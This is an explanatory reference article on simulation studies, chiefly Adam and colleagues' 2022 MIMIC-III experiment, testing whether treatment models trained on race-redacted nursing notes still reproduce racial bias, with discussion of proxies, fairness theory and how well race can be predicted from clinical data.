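# Simulation studies of whether models trained on race-redacted clinical data reproduce racial bias in treatment decisions

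## What the experiments ask, and the terms needed to follow them

A computer model can learn to recommend treatment from hospital records of how doctors treated past patients. If the doctors treated Black patients less readily than White patients with the same complaint, the model can learn to do the same. The obvious precaution is to delete every mention of race from the records before training. Simulation studies of race-redacted clinical data test how well this prevents the model from reproducing the bias.

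A hospital might train a model to recommend painkillers, using old emergency department notes and the decision made in each case. Its doctors gave painkillers to a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients in comparable pain. Before training, an engineer removes the race field and strips words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from the text. The question is whether the model still recommends painkillers less often for Black patients. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with real nursing notes and an invented treatment decision, and found that it did, though the gap was smaller than in the training data.

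### How a model learns from recorded decisions

A supervised model learns from examples, each of which has inputs and a label, the answer the model is trained to predict. In the hospital's case, the inputs are the patient's notes and the label is whether a doctor gave the drug. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones, because the data don't include what the doctor should have done.

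Label bias is systematic error or unfairness, affecting one group, in the recorded decisions or outcomes that a model learns to predict. For example, if a White patient and a Black patient arrive with the same broken wrist and only the White patient gets morphine, training treats both decisions as correct. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on its admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had before it. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) notes that historical bias can remain even when developers carry out every step of the work as well as possible.

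Clinical notes must be converted to numbers before a model can use them. The simplest method, called bag-of-words, lists every word in the whole collection and counts how often each one occurs in a given patient's notes. This discards word order, so "pain, no fever" and "fever, no pain" become the same row of counts even though they mean different things.

Logistic regression turns the counts into a probability. Each word gets a weight, positive if it tends to go with treatment and negative if it tends to go with no treatment. The model multiplies each word's count by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*. It converts *z* to a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that best fit the recorded decisions, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from relying too heavily on rare words.

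The model's output probability is called the score, and a score above the threshold counts as a recommendation to treat. Suppose, with weights invented for this example, that the constant is −0.5, "fracture" has a weight of +1.2 and "husband" has a weight of +0.3. A note that contains "fracture" once gives *z* = 0.7 and a score of 0.67. A second note that contains both words once gives *z* = 1.0 and a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.70, the model recommends a painkiller for the second patient but not the first.

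The studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model that guesses race from notes has an AUC of 0.8, it gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen White patient 80% of the time. Researchers use AUC to measure both how well a model predicts treatment and how well a model can recover race from redacted notes. A high AUC is desirable when predicting treatment, but when recovering race it means the notes still contain information about race despite the redaction.

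These experiments need real patient records that outside researchers may use, and hospitals restrict access to theirs. Many researchers therefore use MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adam and colleagues point out that many studies of clinical text rely on it alone. It holds nurses' and doctors' free-text notes and stores patients' self-reported race separately, so a researcher can redact the notes and still check results against the recorded race. Its patients were all in intensive care at one hospital, whereas the example is set in an emergency department.

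### Why deleting race may not be enough

Race-redacted data are patient records with explicit mentions of race removed. For example, "52-year-old Black woman with flank pain" becomes "52-year-old woman with flank pain". Some of the remaining information is correlated with race. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that can be used to guess a patient's race when the record doesn't state it. The word "husband" is a weak proxy. Adam and colleagues found it more often in the Boston notes for White women than for Black women, even among married patients.

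A little algebra shows how a proxy carries the disparity. Suppose doctors treat 80% of White patients and 70% of Black patients who have a given condition, and race is the only thing that sways them. Among patients with the condition, a model that fits such data perfectly, without seeing race, will give each one the score

0.70 + 0.10 × (probability that the patient is White, given the notes).

If the notes contain no trace of race, that probability is the same for every patient, and so is the score. If they do, the score rises with the probability. A patient whose notes indicate a 90% probability of being White scores 0.79, and one whose notes indicate a 20% probability scores 0.72 (this reference's own arithmetic). No step of the training singles out race. Training adjusts the weights on "husband" and thousands of other words to predict the recorded decision, and they pick up race because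 race helps predict it. The threshold determines whether the difference in scores changes who is treated. At 0.75 only the first patient is treated, while at 0.50 both are.

In practice, too, a care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 disadvantaged Black patients even though race was not among its inputs. In one of the twelve studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, on postpartum depression, researchers improved fairness more by giving the training examples different weights than by deleting race from the data.

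### Race-free formulas are a different matter

Removing race from a clinical formula is different from redacting it from patient data, though the two sound alike. Doctors judge kidney function by the eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, calculated from a blood test, age and sex. The formula used to include race as well. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that the race term raised Black patients' results by around 16% to 21%, which could mask severe disease and delay a transplant. A new equation without race came out in 2021. The US transplant network also required transplant programs to submit corrections for Black patients already on the waiting list.

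In the kidney equation, race was a visible term, and anyone could work out how it changed a given patient's result. The equation's developers had also fitted it to laboratory measurements of kidney filtration, so the labels were not doctors' decisions. A model trained on redacted notes has no race term to remove. Its builders have already deleted race from the notes, and any remaining disparity is in the labels, which the model learns through many small weights. Success with the kidney equation is therefore poor evidence that redacting training data will work.

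The campaign to remove race from clinical formulas is well advanced but uneven. KFF's November brief, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. The 2024 international kidney guideline, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), rules out the use of race in any eGFR equation. But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reported in October that health systems have adopted the race-free 2021 equation unevenly, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch for decisions about medication. In California, the California Health Care Foundation finds race-based formulas embedded in record systems and laboratories, with no consistent inventory of them. Since May 2025, federal rules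 have required health care providers to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination from their decision tools. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues discuss these rules in relation to lung-function tests, but the wording is broad enough to cover trained models too.

Removing race from a clinical equation can leave care largely unchanged. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) reports that the new kidney equation classified Black patients as having more severe stages of disease, as intended, but referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not meaningfully change.

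### How large the real disparities are

The simulations assume that real treatment decisions contain racial gaps. For acute pain, the main evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Lee, Le Saux and colleagues (2019), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain*, screened 763 articles and kept 14 studies from US emergency and urgent care, with 7,070 White, 3,125 Black and 1,538 Hispanic patients. Eight of the 14 studies dealt with broken long bones, which are useful for studying gaps in pain treatment because few people dispute that they are painful.

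The pooled result for receiving any pain medication, comparing Black patients with White patients, was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83) in a random-effects model, which allows the true gap to differ between studies. A fixed-effect model, which assumes one common gap, gave 0.64. For Hispanic patients, the random-effects result was 0.75, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.09 that includes 1, the value for no difference.

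The figure of 0.60 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of patients treated divided by the number not treated, so a department that treats 80 patients in 100 has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Lee and colleagues misread their result as "40% less likely", when an odds ratio of 0.60 means 40% lower odds. How much less likely a Black patient is to get treatment also depends on how often White patients get it. The table gives this reference's own calculations for three assumed rates.

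| White patients treated | Black patients treated, at an odds ratio of 0.60 | Gap in percentage points | Black patients less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 7.0 | 35% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 9.4 | 12% |

This matters because an experimenter building a realistic simulation has to choose a gap in percentage points. Adam and colleagues cite a figure that Black patients are about 30% less likely than White patients to receive pain treatment in emergency care. Taken literally, if 80% of White patients were treated, 56% of Black patients would be, a gap of 24 points. With the same 80% baseline, the odds ratio from the meta-analysis gives a gap of about 9 points.

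The pooled number also hides disagreement among the studies. Five of the studies on long-bone fractures found no significant link between race or ethnicity and pain medication. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the gap was growing or shrinking over time, and they had no data on whether patients' pain went away. They also raise the possibility that individual doctors treat their patients alike, and that the gap arises because Black and White patients tend to go to different emergency departments, which treat pain differently.

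Newer work mostly finds that the gap persists. A study of more than 200,000 US emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020, described by its researchers in Fortune (2023), found that White patients were 26% more likely to get opioids and Black patients were 25% more likely to get only non-opioid painkillers, although the type and severity of pain did not differ significantly by race. *Disparity in pain medication prescribing persists* (Flint, 2025) summarises a comparison of injury visits in the early 2000s and the late 2010s, which also found that non-White patients were still undertreated. Both studies use the same federal survey, so the second only partly confirms the first.

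*Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* (Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of what patients wanted, which most studies lack. Among 735 people with back or kidney-stone pain, 21.8% of Black patients and 15.0% of White patients had said they wanted an opioid but went home without a prescription for one. The difference is modest for a sample of this size, with a p-value of about 0.03 for Black against White patients (this reference's own arithmetic). The percentages are based on all patients in each group, including those who never wanted an opioid, so part of the gap could come from a difference in how many wanted one. The patients enrolled between 2017 and 2019.

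### Why researchers invent the decision

Without a simulation, researchers could train a model on a hospital's real decisions and check whether it recommends treatment less often for Black patients, but the result would be hard to interpret. Some untreated patients did not need the drug, could not safely take it, or turned it down. Nobody knows which patients should have received treatment, so a researcher could not tell how much of a gap is bias.

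Better records reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an experiment in which clinicians saw each patient's treatment preference and risk of opioid misuse. Black patients were still less likely to get opioids, so a lack of that information cannot be the whole explanation. Records can also be incomplete. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) studied over 4.7 million US ambulance encounters. Among injured patients with high pain scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to get pain relief. Ambulance crews were also less likely to record a pain score for minority patients. A researcher who compares only patients with equal recorded pain therefore leaves out some of the patients most relevant to the comparison.

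A semi-synthetic experiment avoids this problem by combining real patient records with invented treatment decisions. The experimenter randomly selects which patients have the condition being treated, making them eligible for treatment. The experimenter then assigns treatment at chosen rates, say to 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients. The difference of 10 percentage points is the injected bias, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.58 (this reference's own arithmetic), close to the pooled figure of Lee and colleagues. Because eligibility is random, medical need cannot account for the difference.

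Suppose the trained model then recommends treatment for 78% of eligible White patients and 75% of eligible Black patients, none of whom it has seen before. The recommendation gap is 3 percentage points, and apart from chance, only the injected bias could have caused it. In the hospital's real records, the same gap might reflect bias or a difference in the share of patients in each group who needed the drug.

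## The 2022 experiment on race-redacted nursing notes

Adam and colleagues found that models could often guess a patient's race from redacted nursing notes, but that 42 physicians who read a sample of the notes could not. They accept that guessing race isn't harmful in itself, so in the last part of their paper they used a simulation to test whether the remaining racial information would also affect who gets treatment.

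### The patients and the invented decision

The experiment's MIMIC-III cohort had 25,199 White and 2,833 Black patients, including newborns. The researchers kept all 2,014 Black adults and randomly selected 2,014 White adults, which gave them 4,028 patients with real nursing notes. They then randomly assigned half of these patients an invented condition, which could represent something like acute pain and was equally common in both groups.

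Next they invented the decision to treat, favouring White patients among those with the condition. The one pair of rates that Adam and colleagues spell out is 80% and 70%, and they tried injected biases from 10 up to 50 points. For the 10-point case, the expected numbers in a single run look like this (this reference's own arithmetic):

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,014 | 2,014 |
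| Eligible patients | 1,007 | 1,007 |
| Eligible patients in the training portion (80%) | 806 | 806 |
| Of those, treated | 644 | 564 |
| Eligible patients in the test portion (20%) | 201 | 201 |

So the whole of the bias, as the model meets it in training, is about 80 missing treatments among some 1,600 eligible patients.

### Training and results

The model was a logistic regression on word counts with an L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero by adding a constant times the sum of their squares to the quantity that training minimises. Before counting, Adam and colleagues dropped very common words such as "the" and reduced the others to their dictionary forms. That left 54,432 distinct words, about 17 times the number of patients in the training portion (this reference's calculation). Another input recorded whether the patient had the invented condition. The inputs did not include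 race or any other demographic field that might stand in for it.

The model needed the condition as an input because the condition was simulated, so the real nursing notes could not show who was eligible for treatment. Without that input, a well-fitted model would have given everyone a score near 37.5%, the overall treatment rate at 80% and 70% (this reference's own arithmetic), and could not have distinguished patients in pain from those who were not.

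Adam and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the patients, tested it on the other 20%, and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals over 100 simulations. A single run would have been too noisy to be of much use. The test portion had about 201 eligible patients of each race, with yes-or-no recommendations for roughly three quarters of them. That gives the gap between the races a standard error of about 4.3 points (this reference's own arithmetic), so a true gap of 3 points would often vanish or change sign.

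On average, the model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, and the difference was statistically significant whether the injected bias was small or large. An injected bias of 10 points produced a recommendation gap of about 3 points, and a bias of 30 points produced a gap of nearly 10. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller than the injected bias because models do not predict race perfectly. If the notes leave a patient's race in doubt, the model's score stays between the treatment rates for White and Black patients.

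The researchers conclude that deleting explicit mentions of race doesn't prevent a model from inferring it, and that a model trained in a "seemingly race-blind fashion" can still reproduce bias in past care. They want developers to audit any model trained on clinical notes for racial bias, both before and after hospitals start using it. They don't trust human reviewers to catch the problem, because a physician who can't tell that a word hints at race won't object when a model relies on it.

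Adam and colleagues call the result "perhaps not surprising", and they are right about the general principle. Computer scientists call deleting a protected attribute "fairness through unawareness", and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites papers from as early as 2008 on how proxies undermine it. Adam and colleagues added a demonstration on clinical notes, and they knew of no earlier one.

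The model is trained to predict treatment decisions, not race, and those decisions are weak evidence of race. If 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of other eligible patients are treated, an eligible patient who got the treatment is White with a probability of 53%, and one who didn't is White with a probability of 40% (this reference's own arithmetic). According to the reported numbers, an ordinary logistic regression could still extract a racial pattern from 1,600 such decisions spread over 54,432 words, which wasn't obvious in advance.

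### What each choice isolates

In a real emergency department, "fracture" in a patient's notes predicts painkillers because fractures hurt. The simulation assigns an invented condition at random, so patients with "fracture" in their notes are no more likely to have it than anyone else. The decision to treat depends only on this condition and on race. Once the model is given the condition, the notes can therefore systematically improve its predictions of treatment only by providing information about race.

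"Systematic" here distinguishes the bias from chance associations. Because there are far more words than patients, some words will happen to be more common among treated patients in a given run, and the model will give them weight. These chance associations favour White patients in one run and Black patients in another, so they largely cancel over 100 simulations, while the bias pushes in the same direction every time.

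Adam and colleagues found that "sickle" was one of the words most predictive of Black patients. It comes mostly from mentions of sickle-cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, so a model trained on good decisions should treat the word as a reason to give painkillers. In the simulation, the word carries no information about need, and its link with race would tend to lower the score. This isolates the effect of the link with race, but it also means the result can't be applied directly to a hospital, where the word's link with pain would also push the score up.

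The other design choices rule out other explanations. The full cohort is 90% White, but the model was trained on equal numbers of Black and White patients, so it can't do worse for Black patients merely because it had fewer of them to learn from. It was tested on new patients, so it can't simply repeat decisions it memorised. The experiment also varied the amount of injected bias, and the recommendation gap grew with it, as expected if the bias causes the gap.

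### What Adam and colleagues did not report

The paper describes the simulation in about a page and omits several details that affect the meaning of the 3-point gap. It defines the gap only as how much less likely the model was to recommend treatment for a Black patient than for a White one.

That definition fits two calculations. The researchers may have applied a threshold and counted the patients above it, or they may have averaged the scores in each group and subtracted. The choice can determine whether there is a gap at all. At rates of 80% and 70%, a model that had learned the pattern exactly would score every eligible patient between 0.70 and 0.80. The software library they cite, scikit-learn, uses a threshold of 0.50 unless the user changes it, so every eligible patient would be above the threshold and the gap would be zero. A gap of 3 points in thresholded answers would need a different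 threshold, or scores that scatter widely enough for some eligible patients to fall below 0.50. That much scatter is quite likely with 17 words per patient, so the published numbers don't show which calculation they used.

It is also unclear whether Adam and colleagues measured the gap over eligible patients or all patients. Half of the patients lack the condition, and a competent model recommends treatment for almost none of them, so counting everyone roughly halves the gap. If the 3-point gap is over eligible patients, the pass-through is 30%. If it is over all patients, the gap among eligible patients is about 6 points and the pass-through is about 60% (this reference's own arithmetic). The first reading is more natural because the paper defines the injected bias over eligible patients, but Adam and colleagues don't confirm it.

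The paper reports no run with an injected bias of zero, which would show whether the procedure creates a gap by itself. The reported gap is 3 at a bias of 10 and 10 at a bias of 30. A straight line through these two results gives a gap within about half a point of zero when the bias is zero (this reference's own arithmetic), which offers some reassurance that the procedure does not create one.

They also don't report a run in which the model could see race, which is the more serious omission. They attribute the shrinkage of the gap to imperfect guesses about race, which is plausible but untested. The penalty on large weights or the small number of patients could also shrink the gap. A model that could see race would be trained with the same penalty and on the same sample, so a comparison would show how much of the shrinkage is due to redaction.

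Smaller gaps in the description would make the work harder to repeat. Adam and colleagues give no treatment rates for biases above 10 points, so a bias of 50 could mean 80% against 30% or 100% against 50%. They also don't give the strength of the penalty or say whether each simulation drew new White patients or only a new condition, new decisions and a new split. Either way, every simulation included all 2,014 Black adults, so the confidence intervals mainly reflect chance in the simulated parts of the data and don't measure how the result would vary with another hospital's patients.

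The paper's appendices cover only patient characteristics, the words removed from a second hospital's notes, and a test of two-word phrases for detecting race. MIT's repository holds only the paper. Adam's website lists the paper without code, and the later work listed there is mostly about organ transplants and clinical trials.

The treatment simulation appears to have no published replication. The closest later work, published by Abulibdeh and colleagues in February 2026, returns to race detection. Leo Anthony Celi, who also worked on the 2022 paper, is a co-author. According to *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, the researchers compared how well language models predict race from clinical notes, then added rules meant to make the models perform more evenly across race, sex and age. The rules reduced bias in some models and made others less accurate.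 UHN's description doesn't mention biased treatment decisions, so the study neither supports nor undermines the 3-point figure.

### Would notes without racial information be enough?

Near the end of their account of the simulation, Adam and colleagues remark that the absence of racial information in data is known to be "a sufficient condition" for fair recommendations. If they are right, the only problem with redaction is that it leaves some racial information in the data. Whether they are right depends on what "fair" means.

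Their source for it is *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, a 2018 paper on adversarial training by Madras, Creager and colleagues. Madras and colleagues trained one model to rewrite each person's data as a new set of numbers, and a second model, the adversary, to guess the person's group from those numbers. They scored the adversary by adding the share of each group that it identified correctly and subtracting 1, so blind guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. They proved that no yes-or-no model using the rewritten data can have a gap in recommendation rates between groups larger than the best possible adversary's score.

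The proof is that any model with a gap can be used as an adversary. If a model recommends treatment for 78% of White patients and 75% of Black patients, an adversary can guess "White" whenever the model recommends treatment and "Black" otherwise. These guesses are right for 78% of White patients and 25% of Black patients, so the score is 0.78 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.03, exactly the recommendation gap (this reference's own arithmetic). Therefore, if no adversary can beat blind guessing, no model can have a gap.

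This secures demographic parity, meaning equal recommendation rates in the two groups. That is the right standard in the simulation, where both groups are designed to have the same need, so the remark holds there. But a model can meet this standard and still treat patients poorly. If it recommended a painkiller for 75% of eligible patients of each race, it would leave a quarter of them in pain.

Outside the simulation, need can differ between groups, and then the remark no longer holds. Suppose that a ward has equal numbers of Black and White patients, and that 60% of the Black patients and 40% of the White patients need a drug. A patient who needs it is then more likely to be Black, so data that reveal need also reveal something about race. Removing all information about race would therefore mean removing some information about need. If the model then recommended the drug for half of each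 group, at best every White patient who needed it would get it, but only 83% of the Black patients who needed it would, and 10% of all White patients would get it without needing it (this reference's own arithmetic).

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when the true rates differ between groups, no method can reduce the combined error across the groups below a certain minimum, and that this minimum rises as the data hide group membership better.

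Madras and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity is less useful when the underlying rates differ. They prove a separate result for equalized odds, which requires both groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. For that result, the adversary must receive the correct label as well as the rewritten data. The data must therefore hide race among patients with the same label, not only among patients in general.

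Equalized odds would be a bad standard for the 2022 simulation because its labels are the biased decisions. A model that copied every decision would make no errors for either race, so it would satisfy equalized odds while keeping the full 10-point gap.

A guarantee of equal rates also holds only for the population in which someone has checked it. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no data representation can ensure demographic parity for every model in every possible population. A hospital could establish that its notes do not reveal patients' race, but the same kind of notes could reveal it in another city where a neighbourhood's name is a strong clue.

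Removing every trace of a hidden attribute is hard, even with a method designed to do it. Madras and colleagues applied their adversarial method to the insurance and medical records of over 60,000 patients to hide whether each patient was above or below 70. A newly trained model could still guess the age group from the resulting data with 76.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74% of the time, and the best accuracy on data prepared without the adversary was 78.7%.

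## Removing race from the data and measuring what remains

Redaction is a much cruder way to hide race than the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. It deletes particular words and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Someone has to choose those words, then test how well a model can still predict race from what remains.

### Choosing the words to delete

Adam and colleagues chose which words to redact by training a logistic regression to predict patients' self-reported race from the unredacted notes. They read through the words with the largest weights and picked out those that could name a race. The list had "African-American", "African", "Black" and "Creole" for Black patients, and "Caucasian" and "White" for White patients. They deleted every occurrence of these words, regardless of capitalisation or hyphenation.

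The researchers also had nursing notes from a second hospital, Columbia University Medical Center in New York. Those notes still contained identifying details, so the researchers also deleted eight area codes and 13 words for places and hospitals, including "718", "Harlem" and "Jamaica".

A list like this removes some words that don't refer to race and misses some that do. Deleting every "white" and "black" also changes "white blood cells" and "black, tarry stools", which are a sign of bleeding in the gut. This did no damage in the treatment simulation, where the notes carried no information about medical need, but it would make a real hospital's model slightly worse. Some explicit mentions of race probably survived, because the list doesn't include "AA", for African American. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026), which uses sentences from the same Boston database, gives "Pt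 is 42 yo AA female" as an example of a direct mention of race.

Language models can do better than word lists because they take context into account. The best evidence comes from police reports, not medicine. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from reports with race removed, and Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to remove it. Before redaction, 25.5% of the reports in their sample explicitly mentioned race or ethnicity. The team's 2019 tool, based on text patterns and name recognition, left such mentions in 7.0% of reports when run without tailoring to each police department, compared with 0.2% for the new tool. An earlier version of the new tool missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man, and the team fixed this only after checking its output.

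Deleting every explicit mention of race may change few documents. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race mentioned in only 4.3% of the Boston discharge summaries they studied. If nursing notes are similar, redaction leaves the great majority of them unchanged.

### How well a model can still guess race

Adam and colleagues trained new models to test whether race could still be predicted from their redacted notes. They pooled all of each patient's notes, about 24 per patient in Boston by this reference's calculation. They trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the other 30%, using ten random splits. The best model combined logistic regression with xgBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Logistic regression alone reached 0.78 in Boston.

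The researchers describe this as accurate prediction, which is fair when the model compares a Black patient with a White one but generous when it guesses the race of a single patient. Suppose the model's scores for Black and White patients follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.83, a cut-off halfway between the curves would classify about 75% of each group correctly. Only 10% of the Boston patients were Black, so three out of four patients whom the model labelled Black would be White (this reference's own arithmetic). The notes therefore provide some evidence of race but leave it uncertain for most patients.

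An earlier attempt by Boag and colleagues (2018), also using the Boston database, was much less successful, separating White patients from all others with an AUC of only 0.62. Adam and colleagues attribute this to the pooling of very different minority groups into one category. That is sensible, but they didn't rerun their own model with the groups pooled, so the difference could also come from the models or the choice of notes.

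The word most predictive of race in the Boston data was "mongolian", from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a blue-grey birthmark that is common in newborns with darker skin. About a fifth of the patients were newborns, but this word doesn't seem to account for much of the result, because the AUC was about the same in the adult intensive care units (0.80 to 0.83) as for newborns (0.81). The adult result matters for the treatment simulation, which included only adults, so mentions of this birthmark could have contributed little to it.

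Adam and colleagues then tried removing more words. Without the common skin-related words, the AUC in Boston fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Without the 25 words most predictive of each race, it fell to 0.73. Deleting up to 50 words beyond the explicit ones therefore removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance (this report's calculation). The researchers conclude that racial information is deeply embedded in the text. Their results support this for deletions of up to 50 words, but don't show how quickly the AUC would fall if 500 were deleted.

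The police study found a larger effect from removing whole categories of information. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate each report for clues to race in many categories, such as names, places and manner of speech. They then trained a logistic regression on the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. When they compared reports from the same county, the AUC was 0.821 with all the ratings. It fell to 0.702 without the categories that California's rules cover, and to 0.627 when they also dropped locations and further physical details such as hairstyle. Dropping a rating is equivalent to redacting that category perfectly, so race would be somewhat easier to predict from actual redacted reports.

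Tests with newer language models on medical notes reach a similar conclusion, though not with redacted text. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave discharge notes from a later version of the Boston database to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and saved the numbers it computed internally. They left the race field out of the input but did not remove race words from the notes. A simple classifier then used these numbers to predict which of five recorded racial groups each patient belonged to. The groups were equally common, so chance accuracy was 20%. The classifier was right about 32% of the time using the average of the numbers over the whole input, and about 23% of the time using only those for the last position.

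The gap between those two results shows a general weakness of the method. Although a high AUC shows that clues to race remain, a low one may only mean that the classifier used did not detect them in the part of the data it was given.

### What physicians could tell from the same notes

Adam and colleagues also tested whether physicians could infer race from redacted notes, as the models had. They showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes from Boston, five about Black patients and five about White patients, and asked them to identify each patient's race and rate their confidence. The physicians were right 54% of the time. They rated about 75% of their answers a complete guess, the lowest confidence rating. When they claimed to have "some idea" of the patient's race, they were right only 40% of the time, though there were just 43 such answers. They seem to have mostly guessed "White" by default,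 since they correctly identified 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients.

The physicians' score of 54% and the model's AUC of 0.83 don't show that the model beats physicians, because of how the researchers picked the survey's ten notes. The model had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and its predictions for the other two were uncertain. If the uncertain ones count as coin flips, the model would score 50% on these notes (this reference's own arithmetic), slightly below the physicians. The 0.83 also comes from pooling all of a patient's notes, while the physicians judged each patient from a single note.

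The survey does show that physicians found these ten notes uninformative about race, and Adam and colleagues base their distrust of human reviewers on this result. But a reviewer who inspects a model may see a list of its most heavily weighted words, and spotting words that signal race on that list is easier than guessing race from a note. Few American physicians would overlook "baptist" or "kosher", though they might well miss "reddened".

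*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a model with three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience, on the same 480 chest X-rays, with equal numbers of patients from each demographic group. It reports that the model recognised demographic attributes better than the radiologists did.

### Where the clues come from

The words left after redaction are clues to race for different reasons, and what a hospital would lose by deleting them depends partly on those reasons.

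Some of the words that indicate a patient's race also reflect disease. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) were associated with Black patients at both hospitals, and these conditions are more common among Black Americans. Doctors need to know about them. Deleting "sickle" to hide race, for example, would also hide a reason to give painkillers.

Other clues to race reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write down. In Boston, "reddened", "pale", "bruising" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) all suggested that a patient was White. Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for bruising to be rarer in Black patients. They suspect that nurses may be missing it on darker skin, although they acknowledge that their analysis can't establish this. If they are right, deleting the word "bruising" would hide evidence of a failure of care without correcting it.

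Descriptions of families and behaviour also differed. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% of White patients and 22% of Black patients. "Difficult" was slightly more common in notes about Black patients (27.9% against 24.9%). Part of that difference comes from "difficult stick", which means only that a patient's veins are hard to find, but "very difficult" was also more common (4.9% against 3.9%). In one test, the researchers added a sentence calling the family "loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient, and SciBERT, a language model they had trained to predict race, changed its prediction from Black to White.

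Clinical notes can contain both more negative and more positive language about Black patients. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025) found that Black patients had higher odds of having stigmatising language in their records. After adjustment for other factors, they also had higher odds than White patients of having notes that described respect for their preferences (odds ratio 1.19). Either difference would help a model guess a patient's race.

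The last group of clues comes from culture, language and address. In New York, "baptist" and "bible" pointed to Black patients, and "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian" to White ones. These words usually have little to do with treatment, so deleting them loses the least clinical information, but they vary from city to city. "Kosher" was among the ten strongest words for White patients in New York but not in Boston, so a word list built at one hospital will miss clues at another.

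General-purpose language models have learned such associations before they see any hospital's data. Hu and colleagues examined three of these models using Boston sentences that mention a patient's language or country but not race. In all three, the internal pattern for White patients was close to words about Russia, and the pattern for Black patients was close to words about the Caribbean.

### Race in vital signs, diagnosis codes and images

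Measurements contain clues to a patient's race even without the clinical notes. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen recorded in US intensive care units. They matched patients on diagnosis, sex, age and severity of illness to limit how much those differences affected the predictions. The AUC was 0.74 for Black against White patients, 0.74 for Hispanic against Black patients and 0.67 for Hispanic against White patients.

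Pulse oximeters are part of the explanation. They estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin colour affects their readings. When the researchers used oximeter readings with heart and breathing rates, the AUC for distinguishing Black from White patients was 0.72. When they replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measured directly from an artery, it fell to 0.60. How often staff took the measurements predicted race less well, with an AUC of 0.57.

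The kind of model also made a difference. Logistic regression scored 0.61 on the full set of vital signs, while a tuned xgBoost scored 0.74. But logistic regression scored 0.73 when given only the oximeter readings and the heart and breathing rates. More information shouldn't make a well-fitted model that much worse, so the figures for individual models deserve some caution, especially with only 844 patients in each group.

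In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2024) predicted race from hospital records that track patients over time, with an AUC of up to 0.810. Sex and age were easier to predict, with AUCs of 0.851 and 0.869.

Diagnosis codes have been known to carry information about race since at least 2018, when Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky published *RIDDLE*. They wanted to fill in missing race fields for researchers, and used diagnosis codes, age and sex to sort more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York into four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Other. The average AUC was 0.833. Their model picked the right group for 67% of patients, a modest improvement on the 53% it would have got right by always choosing "Other". Sickle-cell anaemia pointed to Black and Hispanic patients and Lyme disease to White patients,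 but the strongest predictors also included routine entries such as screening mammograms and general check-ups.

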